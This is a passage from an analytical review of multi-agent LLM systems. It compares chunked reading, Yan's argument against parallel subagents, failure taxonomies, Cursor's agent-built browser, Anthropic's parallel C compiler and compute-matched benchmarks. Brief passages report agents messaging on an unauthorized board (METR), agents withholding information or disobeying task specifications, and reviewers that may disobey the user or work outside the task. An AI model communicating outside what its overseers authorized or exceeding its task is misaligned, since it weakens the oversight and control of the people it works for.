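Xu and colleagues ran the chunked systems only on texts of 128,000 tokens, so they did not measure the length at which chunking starts to outperform a single reading. Their results for single readings of shorter texts allow a rough estimate of that length, assuming chunked systems do at least as well on shorter texts as at 128,000 tokens.

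| Single reading | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number, GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Number, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Number, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Key-value, GPT-4o | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Key-value, Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Key-value, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

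Llama 3.1 70B would score 0.57 on the number task by reading in chunks. By the time the text reached 64,000 tokens, that would be higher than GPT-4o's score from reading it all at once. On the key-value task, reading in chunks would start to beat Llama 3.1 70B's own single reading somewhere between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Llama 3.2 3B would need chunks of a few thousand tokens for the key-value task. On the number task, it scored only 0.23 even with 1,000 tokens, so short chunks would improve its accuracy little.

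These scores only partly support the assumption about how loss grows, which requires loss to more than double when the input grows from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B's loss on the number task did so, rising from 0.94 to 2.41. GPT-4o's rose only from 0.62 to 1.11, and it had no loss on the key-value task at any length. The guarantee that chunking eventually does better depends on the strong model's loss, and the assumption did not hold for the strongest model here over the range tested. Chunking can still do better when the assumption fails, as it did on the number task, but the size of the advantage has to be measured.

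The masked-character task is the closest to the question about the nephew. A worker may see a few of the masked character's lines, while the scenes that identify the speaker are in other chunks. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, 0.07 with 16,000 and 0.17 with 64,000, close to the 0.18 it scored when it read the whole script at once. This fits the pattern expected from task noise, since larger chunks cut fewer connections. GPT-4o mini's scores changed less, ranging from 0.12 to 0.18. Both models also did badly when given the whole script, so chunking could not lower their scores much. A model that could solve the task in one reading would make a better test.

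Xu and colleagues cannot observe the three terms directly, so they infer them from how scores change with chunk size. To estimate aggregator noise, they compare the planner's prompts with simple manual ones. The planner's prompts did better on the number task and the multiple-choice questions, but they changed the workers' instructions as well as the manager's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of merging. The planner could also write bad instructions. For a question about how people plan to dress for a graduation, it told every worker to focus on one of the four possible answers without saying which. A worker that picked the tuxedo might then ignore evidence for business attire in its chunk.

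### What a longer usable context changes

A model's usable context is the length it can read without losing much accuracy. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both have windows of 128,000 tokens, but at that length GPT-4o found every key and Llama 3.1 70B found only 15% of them.

A longer usable context reduces the model noise of a single reading, so a text must be longer before chunking helps. Task noise stays the same if the chunks stay the same size, because a worker that reads chapter 20 perfectly still has not seen chapter 3. But workers that read long inputs well can take larger chunks, which are more likely to contain both chapters. Larger chunks also mean fewer notes, which should reduce aggregator noise, and a manager with a longer usable context can read more notes reliably. Once the whole text fits in the usable context, a single chunk is enough, and both task noise and aggregator noise disappear.

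The models in these experiments are long superseded. Xu and colleagues used models from 2024, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues used older ones (PaLM 2, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3). The crossover at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens may not hold for current models, so a developer using one would have to measure it again.

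## Why parallel subagents make conflicting decisions

Reading one chunk of a novel doesn't change the others, but when several subagents write parts of the same program, the parts have to fit together, and each subagent decides many details that nobody specified. In *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) argued that this makes parallel subagents so fragile that developers should rule them out by default. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and published the post in June 2025, one day before Anthropic described its Research system.

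### The Flappy Bird example

Yan imagines an agent building a clone of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes, the invisible areas that a game uses to detect collisions. It asks another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The first subagent misunderstands and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that does not look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two.

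Yan's first premise is that a subagent lacks the context behind its subtask. In his example, a subagent helping to build a Flappy Bird clone is told to make a background with green pipes. It could make a Super Mario Bros. background instead, because that game has green pipes too and the instruction fits both.

Yan recommends that agents share full traces, the complete records of what they have read, written and done. Copying the original request into every subagent's instructions would tell both subagents which game to build, but Yan argues that real requests are rarely a single sentence. The user may have settled details over several messages, and the agent may have read files or run tools before deciding how to split the work. If the user said in a later message that the game must run on an old phone, a copy of the first message would omit that requirement.

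Sharing full traces does not solve the problem either. Two subagents that have the full trace up to the split could still draw a bird and a background in different styles, such as pixel art and smooth cartoon shapes. The request allows both styles, and neither subagent can see the other's choice because they work at the same time. This illustrates Yan's second premise, that every action carries unstated decisions. When agents act in parallel, some of these decisions will conflict.

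An orchestrator could prevent the clash by fixing the visual style before it starts the subagents, and could do the same for any other decision it foresees. Yan's argument therefore also depends on most real tasks involving too many such decisions to list in advance. He bases this claim on Cognition's experience and gives no measurements. The claim is more plausible for some ways of dividing a task than for others. For example, a subagent that draws the bird and one that saves the high scores share few decisions on which they could conflict.

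His best real example involves no parallel work. In 2024 many coding tools had a large model describe a change in words and a small model rewrite the file accordingly. The small model often made the wrong edit because the description was slightly ambiguous. By 2025 a single model usually did both jobs. The example supports the first premise, that a handover loses context, but not the second.

### One agent with a compressed history

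Yan's simplest remedy is a single agent that does the subtasks one after another. When it draws the background, the finished bird is already in its context. The work takes longer, and on a very large task the context window fills up. For such tasks Yan adds a second model that does a form of compaction, compressing the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition fine-tuned a smaller model to do this. Yan says this compaction is hard to get right and expects even a good version to reach a limit eventually.

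His remedy is hard to carry out if, as his second premise holds, actions carry unstated decisions, because the summary then has to record decisions that nobody wrote down. Suppose the agent sets the bird's falling speed, but the summary records only that the bird is finished. The agent may later space the pipes in a way that makes the game impossible to play. It can reopen the file and look up the speed, which a parallel subagent could not do while the other was still writing it. But the file will not show that the user had already tried a faster bird and rejected it.

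Yan also considered letting parallel agents talk through their differences, as two engineers would. He thought that with the agents of 2025, this would not be much more reliable than using a single agent. He expected the ability to come "for free" as agents got better at communicating with people.

### Reading in parallel and writing in parallel

Anthropic conceded much of this for programming while promoting its multi-agent system for research. It wrote that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can do in parallel than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating and delegating in real time. Yan in turn approved of the subagents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. As of June 2025, they never worked in parallel with the main agent and usually only answered questions. Using them kept the main agent's context from filling up with everything they had read.

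LangChain (2025), which makes software for building agents, compared the two posts and found in both the idea that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Anthropic's subagents search in parallel, but one orchestrator writes the whole report.

The difference is mainly in how hard conflicts are to repair. If two subagents return different revenue figures for the same company, the orchestrator can compare them or have another subagent check. But if they store the same customer records in incompatible formats, other code may depend on both formats before anyone notices.

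Subagents that read also make unstated decisions, such as which year of the chip shortage to research or what to leave out of a report. Conflicts between them are easier to repair than conflicts between subagents that write, but some may be harder to detect because the orchestrator receives only the reports.

### Fourteen ways to fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of failures in these systems, only partly supports Yan. Cemri, Pan and colleagues examined seven multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One and ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents in different jobs. They identified 14 failure modes by studying 150 traces closely, then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 traces. The table gives each mode's percentage of the failures.

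| Group | Share | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44 | Repeating steps (15.7), not knowing when to stop (12.4), disobeying the task specification (11.8), losing the conversation history (2.8), disobeying the role specification (1.5) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32 | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2), drifting from the task (7.4), not asking for clarification (6.8), restarting the conversation (2.2), ignoring another agent's input (1.9), withholding information (0.9) |
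| Checking the result | 24 | Checking incorrectly (9.1), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2), stopping too early (6.2) |

An earlier version of the study had shares of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes.

None of the study's 14 failure modes covers two agents producing incompatible work. The closest are withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and not asking for clarification, which together make up under 10% of the failures. The four most common modes, including the largest in the group on misalignment between agents, could all occur in an agent working alone. The study has no single-agent runs labeled in the same way, so it cannot show which failures came from using several agents.

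The choice of systems also matters. In Magentic-One only one agent acts at a time, so parallel decisions cannot conflict. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied share an orchestrator and a workspace. Three failure modes, which make up about 21% of the failures, are repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation. The paper's claim is that these do not arise when each agent has its own context. That seems too strong for repeated steps, because a subagent with its own context can still run the same failed search twice.

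The base models were also old, such as the GPT-4 and Claude 3 series. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models alone will not remove the failures.

### What Cognition changed in 2026

Ten months after his first post, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent systems now worked in Cognition's products, but he still saw little real use of agents that write in parallel. In most of the systems that worked, one agent did the writing and the others gave advice or criticism.

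Devin writes a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, and a second agent, Devin Review, checks it for bugs. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security vulnerabilities. The two agents then go back and forth to fix most of the bugs before a person opens the pull request.

The reviewer does best when it starts with none of the coding agent's context, which seems to contradict Yan's own principle of sharing context. He explains that a reviewer without the specification has to work out what the code does by reading it, and may question things the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. The reviewer also avoids context rot, since it reads only the changes and whatever else it looks up, while the coding agent may have hours of work in its context.

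The missing context does less harm here because the reviewer does not write the code. The coding agent knows what the user asked for and can reject a suggestion that goes against it. Yan says that without this filter the agents may loop, disobey the user or do work outside the task.

The figures come from Cognition, which sells the reviewer. Yan does not report how many of the reviewer's findings were false alarms, how Cognition judged severity, or how many bugs a reviewer with the full context found.

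The second arrangement is harder to reconcile with having a single writer. A manager Devin splits a large task, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, among child Devins. Yan says the manager coordinates the children "without fragmenting decisions", but the children write code, and he gives no success rate. He also describes failures that fit his 2025 argument, in which managers gave overly detailed instructions without knowing the codebase and assumed that the children knew things they had never been told.

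Child agents also did not, by default, send their manager messages to pass on to other agents. Yan attributes this to a lack of training for it. However, models can start communicating unprompted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes heavy message traffic among OpenAI agents on a board that nobody had authorized. Yan still considers it an open problem how one child's discovery should change the other children's work.

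### Cursor's browser

Two projects in early 2026 let many agents write to one codebase, which Yan had advised against. In the larger one, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents build a web browser called FastRender. Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week.

Cursor's first design gave all agents the same role. They used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents kept the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three, since most of them were waiting. Cursor replaced the locks with a simpler method, but agents still picked small, safe changes and none took on the hard work.

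The final design in Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the entire project and writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand part of the project to a subplanner, which can start subplanners of its own. Workers carry out the tasks, each on its own copy of the code. They have no information about the larger system and do not communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, its planner receives a report on what it did, including any concerns and departures from the plan.

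This breaks both of Yan's principles, since workers get little context and make decisions in parallel. Two things kept the project workable, and the first was how the planners divided the tasks. Lin told Simon Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that most commits (saved sets of changes) had no merge conflicts. But a merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same lines, and workers can make incompatible assumptions in different files without causing a conflict.

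The second was that Cursor tolerated errors. When it required every commit to be error-free, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor then let agents commit code with small errors and move on. Other agents usually fixed the errors soon after, and the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests a final pass to clean up the code before release. Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and merged all changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it.

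At its peak, the system ran about 2,000 agents and made about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin puts token use in the trillions but gives no dollar cost. Willison reproduces a screen showing that one group of agents, working on page styling, had used about 12.9 billion input tokens and 514 million output tokens after 46 hours.

Some of the browser's flaws look like the conflicts that Yan predicted. While several agents were writing a JavaScript engine, another agent needed one immediately and added QuickJS, an existing engine, for someone to remove later. This left the project with two engines. Agents also switched JavaScript off while the new engine was unfinished. Both choices were reasonable for an agent with one task to finish.

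Outsiders found more serious defects. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) cited failing automated checks and people who got dozens of compiler errors when they tried to build the browser. A week later Lin showed Willison a version that could load Wikipedia and CNN, though a little slowly. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) scored the code, by then over 3 million lines, at 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which put it in the bottom 5% of the systems the firm sees. The architecture scored 2.1, a sign of parts that depend too closely on one another. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment and never meant anyone to use it.

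### Anthropic's C compiler

The smaller project had 16 agents and no orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates C code into processor instructions. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, chose its own next task and merged its changes into the shared version when it finished.

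An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system git rejected the second claim. This form of locking worked here although locks had failed at Cursor, perhaps because agents competed only when they tried to claim the same task, whereas every Cursor agent needed the same file. The two systems also used different base models. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

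The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It used 2 billion input tokens, less than a sixth of what the group of browser agents had used in 46 hours. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that passed 99% of the tests in most test suites and could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

Parallel work went well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It broke down on the Linux kernel, where all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled some of the selected files, so agents with different selections could find different bugs. Some files failed only in combination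 with another, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The compiler still has gaps. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because the code it generates for that stage exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations switched off. Agents also tended to write functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and automated checks on each change reduced the problem but did not end it.

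Carlini thinks the compiler came close to the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, and he does not blame these gaps on the use of many agents. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real project.

### Yan's reply about success criteria

In April 2026, Yan called both projects exciting but said that, unlike most real software, they have "a simple, verifiable success criterion".

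This fits the compiler, because GCC supplies a correct answer for almost any input. But a simple criterion is not enough. Whether the kernel builds and runs is a very clear test, yet 16 agents were no better at passing it than one. They could work in parallel only after Carlini replaced this one large test with many smaller ones that could fail separately.

The browser fits less well. Lin chose it partly because public specifications describe in detail how a browser should behave, and because the agents could compare their pages with reference screenshots. However, the specifications did not cover which features mattered most, how fast a page should load or which existing libraries the agents could use. Lin had left these decisions open at first, and gave further instructions after seeing agents make them badly. Agents worked in depth on obscure features and neglected speed until he set time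 limits, and they added unwanted dependencies until a later run came with a list of forbidden libraries. The first version also had an architecture that could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on his instructions.

The browser also scored worst on maintainability and architecture, which its tests did not measure. The compiler partly fits this pattern. Carlini judged its code quality reasonable but well below an expert's. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, was generally impressed by the compiler and concluded that design matters more as AI takes over the implementation. So Yan is right that success depended on what a program could check.

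But both projects had to put work into their criterion. Carlini writes that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Ordinary software might therefore suit parallel agents better if its developers put as much work into tests. Cursor also tried its system on its own editor, replacing one user-interface library with another over three weeks. The agents added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000, and the result passed the automated checks but still needed careful review. The editor is real software with users, so this is evidence against Yan's view, though a migration has an unusually clear goal because the new version should behave like the old one.

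The two subagents in the Flappy Bird example could each produce code that compiles, merges without conflict and passes every test for its own part, even though their visual styles clash. Because the game is a clone, comparing screenshots with the original would reveal the mismatch. A new game would have no original to compare against, so a person or a model would have to look at the whole screen and judge whether the bird fits with the rest of it.

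## One agent against several at the same compute

Neither Lin nor Carlini reports what one agent could have built with the tokens used for the browser and the compiler. As with Anthropic's Research system, the results may therefore be due more to the extra compute than to the use of several agents.

### Why the baseline needs as much compute

In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. Choi and colleagues (2025) tested debates among five agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark, and *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) compares the average accuracies. A single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers 74.7%. The gain over a single attempt came from making five attempts, and the discussion reduced it.

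The vote used less compute than the debate, but it is a fair baseline here because it won. A system without communication that does at least as well on no more compute is enough to show that communication did not help. To show that communication did help, the baseline must have used at least as much compute as the system with communication. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and tool calls as resources that could be matched. No experiment can equalize all six, so researchers should choose which to match before they see the results.

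*PACE* audits nine published studies and includes 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the baseline also made several attempts. However, several of the nine studies are about debate, where every agent works on the whole question, so they provide little evidence about splitting a task.

### Five architectures on six benchmarks

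*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, two of which have an orchestrator. The 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each a combination of model, architecture and benchmark. The first version covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, and its figures still circulate.

In the independent architecture, three agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralized one, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds. In the decentralized one, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid has an orchestrator and also lets the subagents exchange some messages.

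The nine base models were three from OpenAI (GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions), three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). The evaluation used 50 to 100 tasks from each of four benchmarks. Finance Agent consists of questions that take an expert 15 to 30 minutes to answer, PlanCraft involves crafting items in Minecraft, Workbench covers office tasks such as handling email and calendars, and BrowseComp-Plus is the document search test described earlier. The evaluation used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified, which involves fixing real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, which involves work on a command line, because they are expensive to run.

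Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same tools and task prompts. They say they also matched compute, in one place by the maximum number of iterations and in another by reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. Their own settings and measurements make this doubtful. The single agent could take at most 10 iterations, while three subagents with three iterations in each of five rounds could take 45. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralized team 27.7. Their success rates were almost the same, but the single agent achieved 67.7 successes per thousand tokens and the team 21.5, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens. The reasoning tokens could still have been equal if the team's extra tokens went to messages and repeated prompts.

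When a team of agents outperforms a single agent but uses more compute, part of its gain may come from the extra compute. The mismatch matters less when the team loses, since it presumably would not have won with less.

### Financial research and a diorite wall

The table gives the average success rate of the single agent and each team's change relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Centralized | Decentralized | Independent |
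|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | −19.2% | −6.4% | +1.7% |

The hybrid lost the least on PlanCraft (−39.1%) and on SWE-bench Verified (−2.1%), and gained 73.1% on Finance Agent.

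Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. This average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Without Finance Agent it would be about −15%, and without PlanCraft about +10%.

A PlanCraft task, crafting a diorite wall, shows how splitting work among agents can do harm. A single agent finishes in three turns. It looks up the recipe, which calls for six blocks of diorite in two rows of three, moves the blocks onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. The task was almost too short to divide, and the team spent the rest of its effort on messages about it.

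On Finance Agent, one agent read news and regulatory announcements, another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent searched the news and the filings one after the other and did not search widely enough. An orchestrator should help in this situation, but the team also had more turns, and extra turns might help a single agent too.

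The PlanCraft losses partly reflect the experiment's design, because the architecture required the orchestrator to divide the work. Under Anthropic's effort rules, a task like the wall would have gone to one agent. The result therefore shows how much an unnecessary split hurts performance, and an orchestrator that could decline to split might avoid most of the loss.

Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models in centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven mixtures did worse than a team using only the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. For each developer's pair of models, the mixed team did better with the stronger model as subagent than as orchestrator, the opposite of the arrangement in Anthropic's Research system. The two arrangements differed by only two to five points on 100 questions, so this could easily be chance.

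### The 45% ceiling

The paper's best-known claim is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This claim comes from a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent baseline and several measures of coordination. One term multiplies the baseline by the number of agents (on a logarithmic scale). Its coefficient is −0.236 (p = 0.004), so extra agents add less when the single agent already does well.

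To find the ceiling, Kim and colleagues combine this with the coefficient for the number of agents, 0.040. Let P be the single-agent baseline in standard deviations above or below its average. The two terms that involve the number of agents then give

```text
effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P
```

This is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%.

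The first number is too uncertain to support a precise threshold. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so it is not significantly different from zero. Varying only this number across that interval would move the ceiling from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. The calculation also holds every other term fixed, although moving from one agent to several changes the coordination measures.

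The evidence for the interaction weakens under either of two corrections. Its p-value rises to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues allow for the dependence between configurations tested on the same benchmark, and to 0.084 when they correct for the number of terms tested. They still call the ceiling their most robust finding, but the significant results they cite for it are for the baseline term alone. That term's positive coefficient (0.250) shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. There is stronger evidence for a related term, which indicates that architectures with more "error amplification", a measure discussed below, do worse where the baseline is high (p = 0.030 after allowing for the shared benchmarks).

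There are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. On Workbench, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time and the decentralized team 66.4%. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, but the centralized team did much worse. The single agent's success rate was even lower on BrowseComp-Plus, and adding an orchestrator made almost no difference there.

Kim and colleagues also report that the threshold gives the right answer for 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four teams in their table of scores gives the same figure. The table has 18 combinations because it includes Gemini 3 Flash, which is not among the nine models in the main design. The single agent scored 45% or more in nine of them, and no team beat it in eight of those. This is good evidence that teams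 don't help above the threshold, since the best of four teams has four chances to beat the single agent by luck. The evidence that teams help below the threshold is weaker, because the best team beat the single agent in all nine of the other combinations, but the average team did so in only six.

A baseline that is low by chance can also produce an apparent gain. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 solved six of 20 tasks alone, no more than GPT-5 mini, and nine or ten when it worked in a team, whichever team it was. If bad luck lowered the solo score, it also created the gain. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tests the ceiling in conversations with users, and separates this built-in link between a gain and its baseline from a real dependence on the model's ability.

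A high baseline also limits the relative gain. A team that scored 100% would improve on a baseline of 62.9% by only 59%, so a gain as large as the one on Finance Agent would be impossible.

### How well the regression predicts

Cross-validation tests an equation on configurations left out when fitting it. On those configurations, the full equation explains 37.3% of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.373), while an equation with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0%. The measures of coordination and their interactions therefore add very little, although they raise the number of parameters from four to 20. The simple equation does slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters (−238.8 against −236.3, where lower is better).

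The full equation is more useful for ranking architectures. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, while a rule based only on the model's ability did so for 54%. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the ones used to fit it. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation ranked the hybrid first for all three and predicted a 56% success rate. The hybrid scored 39% to 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best with each model.

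The paper also claims that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools. The evidence is a negative coefficient (−0.096) for efficiency multiplied by the number of tools. But the single agent has the highest efficiency of the five architectures, so a negative coefficient should count against it when there are many tools. On Workbench, which has the most tools (16), the decentralized team did better than the single agent. The coefficient is also no longer statistically significant once the shared benchmarks are allowed for.

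Another widely quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures use the tokens in the logs to estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong answers. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect of its own (p = 0.658). An effect would have been very hard to isolate, because each of the five architectures has a single value for all benchmarks and the architectures differ in many other ways.

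The independent team is also a poor test of parallel work because the program only joined its outputs. A majority vote would have removed some of the team's errors, as it did for Choi and colleagues.

### The data processing inequality

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela of Stanford University give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that agents write from that context. The messages depend on the answer only through the context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says that

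```text
I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)
```

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a government report says that Maria Lind was born in Turku and a subagent's summary leaves this out, no later processing of the summary can restore it. A summary that keeps the birthplace tells the orchestrator nothing that the report did not.

The best method for using the full context is also at least as accurate as the best method for using only the messages. If a system that reads only the messages is right 70% of the time, a system with the full context could write the same messages, apply the same method to them and also be right 70% of the time.

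The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that a real model may miss or confuse information in a long or noisy context. The inequality then no longer rules out an advantage from passing messages, because the messages may preserve information that the single agent would have overlooked. Context rot makes this a realistic possibility.

A model also has limited computation. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so the message "83" gives no new information to a reader who has the number, but it saves the reader the work of finding the factor. For this reason, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi argues that only experiments, not the inequality, can settle whether debate or voting does better with the same number of tokens.

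Messages can add information when agents have evidence that the others lack. Suppose three agents each see one random bit, and the question is whether the sum is odd. Each agent can only guess the answer until the other two send their bits. Similarly, subagents that search the web may each find pages that the orchestrator has not seen. A single agent could have found the same pages, but whether it would depends on its searches and its budget, which the inequality does not cover.

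Giving agents separate evidence is not enough if they cannot use it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment with an open model, debaters who each had part of the evidence for a four-choice question did worse than guessing, and worse than debaters whose messages had mismatched content.

### Tran and Kiela's experiments

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on questions that require linking several facts, taken from FRAMES and the four-step portion of MuSiQue. The prompts contained only the question, with no documents, so the models had to rely on what they learned in training. The base models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

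Researchers compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs. In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent receives the results of earlier steps. In the parallel-subtask design, the planner looks for parts that agents can solve at the same time. In the role design, two agents try the whole question, a third collects facts, and a fourth looks for pitfalls. The debate design has two agents. In the ensemble design, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer. The agents in each design shared a fixed budget of thinking tokens, which excluded prompts and final answers.

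The table gives average accuracy over both benchmarks and all four models.

| Thinking-token budget | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
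| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, it leads by less than a point over the three designs in which at least two agents try the whole question. The two designs that split the question remain about three to four points behind, so the results are stronger evidence against splitting the question than against using several agents.

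Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception on MuSiQue. With a budget of 5,000 tokens, its debate scored 47.0, its single agent scored 41.9, and a single agent prompted to think longer scored 45.5. Some of the confidence intervals do not contain their own scores, so they are unreliable for judging which of these differences are real.

Results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 MuSiQue questions suggest that handovers can broaden the reasoning but also lead it off topic. Both systems answered 265 questions correctly, only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the sequential design was right on another 72. Where only the sequential design was right, its reasoning covered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent's. Where only the single agent was right, the sequential design had often drifted away from the question. In 23 of the cases where only the single agent was right,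 the sequential design's reasoning contained the correct answer but its final answer did not. Both systems were wrong on most questions, and the correct answer almost never appeared in their reasoning on these, so the model probably lacked the facts.

Tran and Kiela also tested what happens when the single agent cannot use its context properly. They let Qwen3 think for up to 1,000 tokens, damaged the text of its reasoning and then had it answer. The single agent led by 24.3 to 21.7 when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the sequential design led by 22.5 to 20.0 when they replaced 70%. Heavy masking gave the sequential design a smaller lead, and deleting words gave it none. Adding 30 irrelevant sentences, the change most like a long and cluttered context, left the single agent ahead by 25.6 to 23.3. The predicted reversal therefore occurs, but the clearest case involved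 far worse damage than a working system would face.

### More compute than one agent will use

The budgets in these experiments were upper limits, and the single agent often stopped well before reaching them. With 10,000 tokens available on FRAMES, Qwen3 scored 26.3 both as a single agent and as an ensemble, but it used an average of 1,307 tokens as a single agent and 5,571, more than four times as many, as an ensemble. It is unclear how many tokens Gemini used, because Google treats the budget as a guide and the reported token counts do not match the visible reasoning.

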